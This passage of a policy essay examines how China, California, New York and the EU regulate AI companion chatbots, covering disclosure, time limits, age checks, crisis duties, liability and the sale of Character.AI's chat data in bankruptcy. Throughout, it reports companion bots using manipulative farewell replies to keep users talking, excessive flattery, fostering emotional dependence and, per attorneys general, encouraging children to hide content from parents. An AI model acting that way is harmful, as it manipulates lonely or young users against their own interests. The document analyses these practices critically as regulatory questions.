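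The draft's scope was less clear than the final version's, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The exclusions in the final version help, but a general assistant that someone confides in every night could still qualify. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, still consider the definitions inadequate. They also criticise the rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and propose taking mental state into account. The rules give special protection to minors and older people, but not, for example, to a severely depressed 35-year-old.

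The first American laws required much less. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, as the first with protections tailored to minors. According to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*, James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" and blamed pressure from technology companies.

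California and New York have both since gone further. Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide in 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the second New York law on 28 October.

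Children in California may have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the break reminders and the measures against sexual content. Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the duties that replace these rules start on 1 July 2027, which leaves a six-month gap unless another provision delays the deletion.

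### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Julian De Freitas, who led the research on farewells, objects that disclosure tells users what they already know. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support him, since labelling advice as AI didn't reduce its influence on people. Many users also believe that a companion cares about them even though they know it is software.

Some users are unsure whether they are talking to an AI. Character.AI had a help page for people who suspected that a human was typing the replies, and a nine-year-old may believe a character who claims to be a doctor. A notice that the character is an AI is worthwhile for these users. It costs the company almost nothing and doesn't change how much the company gains from a long conversation.

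Disclosing why a character says something might work better, because teasers are less effective when people sense manipulation. A teaser labeled "We chose this reply because similar ones keep people talking" would probably keep fewer people in the app, so the company would have less reason to use it. Neither SB 1119 nor the Chinese rules require such a label.

### Reminders and time limits

China requires companies to show all users a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) both describe the reminder as a measure for people who seem dependent, but the text of the rules sets a separate duty for those users. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the company must display a prominent notice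 that AI is generating the conversation.

Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening might close the app before the first reminder appears, and someone who checks it 40 times a day for five minutes at a time would never see one. A reminder lowers a company's income only if people act on it, and the company usually designs it. ChatGPT's break prompt is easy to dismiss because it has a large button for carrying on. A company that loses money on most conversations, as Character.AI did, has more reason to make its reminders effective.

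SB 1119 goes beyond reminders by limiting a child's chats to one hour at a time and two hours a day by default, and only a parent can change these limits. Such a limit affects companies differently, as the earlier illustrative figures show. Suppose a user who talks for 80 hours a month has to stop at 60, and monthly retention stays at 80%.

| Income | Lifetime value at 80 hours | Lifetime value at 60 hours |
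|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $10 a month | $30 | $35 |
| Advertising at $0.08 an hour | $12 | $9 |

With a time limit, the advertising company loses a quarter of the user's value, while the subscription company earns more because it spends less on computing. The subscription company would lose money only if the limit annoyed users enough to push monthly retention below about 77%. A time limit therefore gives an advertising company less reason to prolong conversations, but a subscription company can still profit from making a teenager reluctant to quit the service.

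Unless a parent decides otherwise, SB 1119 also turns off push notifications and most long-term memory for children, both of which can encourage return visits. The change to notifications will probably matter more, because Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to attachment. The daily limit applies separately to each company, so a teenager could spend two hours a day with each of three companies' chatbots.

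The closest large test of time limits comes from video games. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues later analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. They couldn't separate children from adults in the data, so they might have missed a fall among children. Children could also have got around the limit by borrowing an adult's account, and they could do so just as easily with a limit on companions.

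### Age limits, and what adults lost

China bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other virtual intimate relationships for everyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind. Companies must also provide a mode for minors that lets parents block particular characters and limit spending.

New York's new law targets chatbot features, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). That could matter more than a ban on romance, since friends were the most common companion role in the Reddit study by Agarwal and colleagues.

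All these rules depend on knowing who is a child. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) reports that companies in New York must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't require a government ID, and then delete the age data. California gives companies a reason to determine users' ages, because those that don't must apply most of the protections for children to adults too.

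In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, 5 million euros for processing personal data without a proper legal basis, informing users poorly and failing to check their ages effectively. The fine gave Luka a reason to fix these problems, but no reason to shorten adults' conversations.

Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat before any law required it to exclude them. After announcing the change in October 2025, it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended it for them in late November. Such an exclusion removes the profit from engaging children if it works, but Kentucky disputes in its lawsuit that Character.AI's does.

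Chinese companies went further than the rules required. Tencent removed the companion service from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. On the day the rules took effect, Alibaba closed the companion service in Qianwen, and ByteDance announced that it would end the one in Doubao. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao's users had three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. The operators of other apps reported an influx of users and began to require ID.

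The closures also took away adults' companions, although the ban on virtual partners covers only minors. The suspended features included romantic partners and recreations of dead relatives (杨, 2026, *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*). An adult who had talked to an imitation of a late parent for a year could have lost it because of a risk to children, or because a large company didn't want the trouble of complying.

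Critics argue that such restrictions remove comfort from people who have little of it. The same article describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher whose children can't always be with her. She talks to a smart speaker every day, finds it patient when she repeats herself, and feels "much more at ease" with it around. Her speaker wasn't among the suspended services, and the rules encourage companionship for older people. But a cautious company may find it simpler to drop such a service than to monitor users for distress.

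The migration may also have worked against the rules' purpose. Companions were a sideline for Doubao and Qianwen, but some users have moved to dedicated apps, which depend on companions for their income and so have more to gain from users' attachment.

### Rules against fostering dependence

Several laws regulate the design of AI companions. China forbids companies to pander to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. It also forbids companies to make dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted by Xinhua, expects these rules to turn companies away from maximising immersion and engagement.

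That may be optimistic, because a product team can aim for retention without mentioning dependence. Regulators will need to look at what the team rewards. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion service and when they reach a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service. If officials also asked to see the labels used to train the reward model, they could find out whether a reply counts as good simply because the user kept writing, as at Chai.

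Another clause bars companies from training models on chats that contain sensitive personal information unless the user separately consents. The chats most useful for learning how to hold a lonely person's attention are likely to contain such information, so companies could no longer use them for training without that consent.

The clearest rule requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to quit by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword, and forbids it from holding the user back by continuing the interaction. A reply such as "No, you're not going" would plainly break this rule if the user had asked to exit. It is less certain that "I should go to bed" counts as a request to exit, and a company could try to recognise only the word "quit". Regulators could check compliance cheaply by repeating the Harvard audit, which used scripted goodbyes.

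The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars). If someone's life or health suffers, the maximum doubles. Character.AI's revenue in August 2026 would have covered the largest fine in about four hours. Losing the service is a much stronger threat than the fine. The authorities can order a company to stop the service, and app stores must check that companions have completed their assessments.

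California instead lists behaviours that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent in conversations with children, including discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance for emotional support, and presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The rule on purchases directly affects income, as do the law's limits on advertising, which stop companies from using personal information from children's chats to target advertising at them. Companies may still choose an advertisement based on a product interest that a child mentions during a session, so conversation keeps some commercial value.

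Lawmakers weakened the bill's link to incentives as they revised it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analysed a June version that defined sycophancy as validating users with the main purpose or effect of optimising engagement. The final law prohibits praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context". An auditor can judge that from a transcript without access to the company's plans, but a chatbot that complies could still have learned other ways to prolong a conversation.

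Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to decide or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social situation. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A farewell reply that keeps someone for another 82 seconds probably doesn't meet that threshold, unless a regulator counts its effect over hundreds of evenings. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so they matter even to a large company.

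### What developers promise

Some developers of general assistants publish their own rules on emotional reliance. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, told them to support users' ties to other people, even when a user regards the assistant as a companion. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection.

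OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. This suggests that a developer can change a model's replies considerably when it tries. The test measured only the replies, so it doesn't show whether users became less reliant.

Voluntary rules leave the engagement incentive in place. A developer under financial pressure can relax them, and a companion company that builds on someone else's model can add instructions that work against them. If a company publishes its rules, however, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise to consumers as deception.

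### Stepping in during a crisis

Crisis measures deal with the most serious harm and have little effect on ordinary use. In China, a companion service must respond to extreme distress with messages that calm the user and encourage them to seek help. If a user's life is clearly at risk or they face a major financial loss, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect at registration.

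Lecher reports that SB 1119 will require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. When the threat is credible and imminent, the bill's text lets companies either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, if this doesn't put the child at risk, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. That choice could protect a teenager who is afraid of a parent, but it could also leave a parent unaware of the threat.

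From July 2027, companies must report to California's suicide prevention office how often they referred users to crisis services. More referrals could mean that more users were in danger, or that a filter wrongly flagged more horror stories. A company could test whether referrals help by randomly assigning users to different wordings and recording how many contacted the helpline, though it would need clinicians' advice to do this safely.

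### Making harm expensive

Liability can make a company pay when its product harms a user. SB 243 lets an injured person recover at least 1,000 dollars for each violation. SB 1119 lets a child who suffers actual harm sue, and the California Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists the default settings and the banned behaviours among the grounds. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to 25,000 dollars, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Courts there could also shut down a chatbot or order a company to destroy data, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

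Suppose clingy replies raised a company's monthly retention from 80% to 81%. The lifetime value of the subscriber in the earlier example, who talks for 40 hours a month, would rise by about $2.10. An award of $1,000 would cancel the gain from about 475 such subscribers, and a $25,000 penalty would cancel the gain from almost 12,000. Even a modest chance of losing in court could therefore make the tactic unprofitable.

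In practice, the chance that a company is held liable for a small harm may be tiny. A family may sue over a death, as Megan Garcia did, but few people will sue over lost sleep or a neglected friend, and those who did would struggle to prove that the app was to blame. Liability therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to prevent rare catastrophes than to prevent small harms to many users.

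State attorneys general can sue on behalf of many people at once, so they can challenge practices that no single user would find worth a lawsuit. Kentucky has sued Character.AI, and eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

The federal government has done less. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. A year later, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI while President Trump warned the states not to regulate it themselves.

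In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry is a study and carries no penalties, but the answers could give regulators internal records that outside researchers lack, connecting a design to both its revenue and its effects.

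The committee's analysis of SB 1119 notes that the American Innovators Network, a trade group, objected that compliance would cost start-ups disproportionately, while OpenAI supported the final law. A large company can spread the cost of an audit over hundreds of millions of users. If small companion apps have to close, their users may move to platforms that can afford both to pay auditors and to run a companion at a loss.

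### Intimate data after a company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its creditors might want to sell its users' conversations. Two days later, 40 attorneys general submitted a notice to the court. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes the data as including private chats about mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds the allegation that chatbots had encouraged children to hide content from their parents. Some of the records may therefore concern matters that a child's family doesn't know about.

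The attorneys general asked for privacy and safety protections in any sale. US bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal data if its privacy policy allows this. Otherwise the court must approve the sale, with an independent ombudsman to advise it on privacy. The planned sale includes adults' histories but not minors' chats.

If a companion app is sold, the buyer needs the chat histories for the companions to remember their users, so deleting them all would hurt people who want to continue. The histories are also useful for training a reward model because they show what made each person stay, pay or come back. Asking users to agree before their chats move to the new owner would be better than moving the chats automatically, both for people who want to continue and for those who don't.

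Leaving the minors' chats out of the sale may not remove everything the company learned from them, because the sale also includes AI models. If the company trained any of these models on teenagers' conversations, deleting the logs would not undo the training.

China's rules give users more control over their chat histories. Users can copy or delete them, and a company generally needs clear consent before passing them to a third party. The rules don't mention a change in ownership of the company itself. SB 1119 stops companies from selling children's data but leaves adults' data to other privacy laws.

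The attorneys general also warned that Character.AI's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them. New York's new law takes effect just as the sale is due to close. The new owner will have to keep the banned features away from children there and meet California's requirements six months later. In states without such laws, it could restore open-ended chat for teenagers, who would bring in advertising income the platform badly needs.

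### Games and training tools

According to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*, California's SB 243 exempts bots limited to game dialogue, and SB 1119 uses the same definition of a companion. A guard who only discusses the city gate is exempt, but he may not be if he also asks about the player's divorce and remembers the answer. This boundary is sensible because it depends on what the character does, though it also means that a game update could bring an exempt character under regulation.

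China's rules have no specific exemption for games. An AI boyfriend in a dating game would count as a virtual partner if it offered continuing emotional interaction, and studios couldn't offer it to minors. But the rules apply only to services that use AI, so a studio could keep making money from players' attachment to scripted characters, like those in *Love and Deepspace*, through written scenes and random draws.

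These laws mostly don't cover training tools. China's rules exclude educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and SB 1119 exempts chatbots that colleges provide only for educational use or that employers provide only for staff. Noora would probably fall outside California's definition anyway, because it offers separate exercises rather than a relationship. A practice partner sold directly to teenagers could qualify as a companion if it stayed in character from week to week. The limits on flattery would then improve the training, but the ban on simulated romantic interest would rule out flirting practice, even for 17-year-olds.

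None of these exemptions depends on how the company charges. An employer's practice tool is exempt whether the supplier charges a fixed fee or bills for every hour staff use it. Buyers can reduce the incentive to maximize hours by tying part of the fee to how well learners interact with people after the practice has ended.
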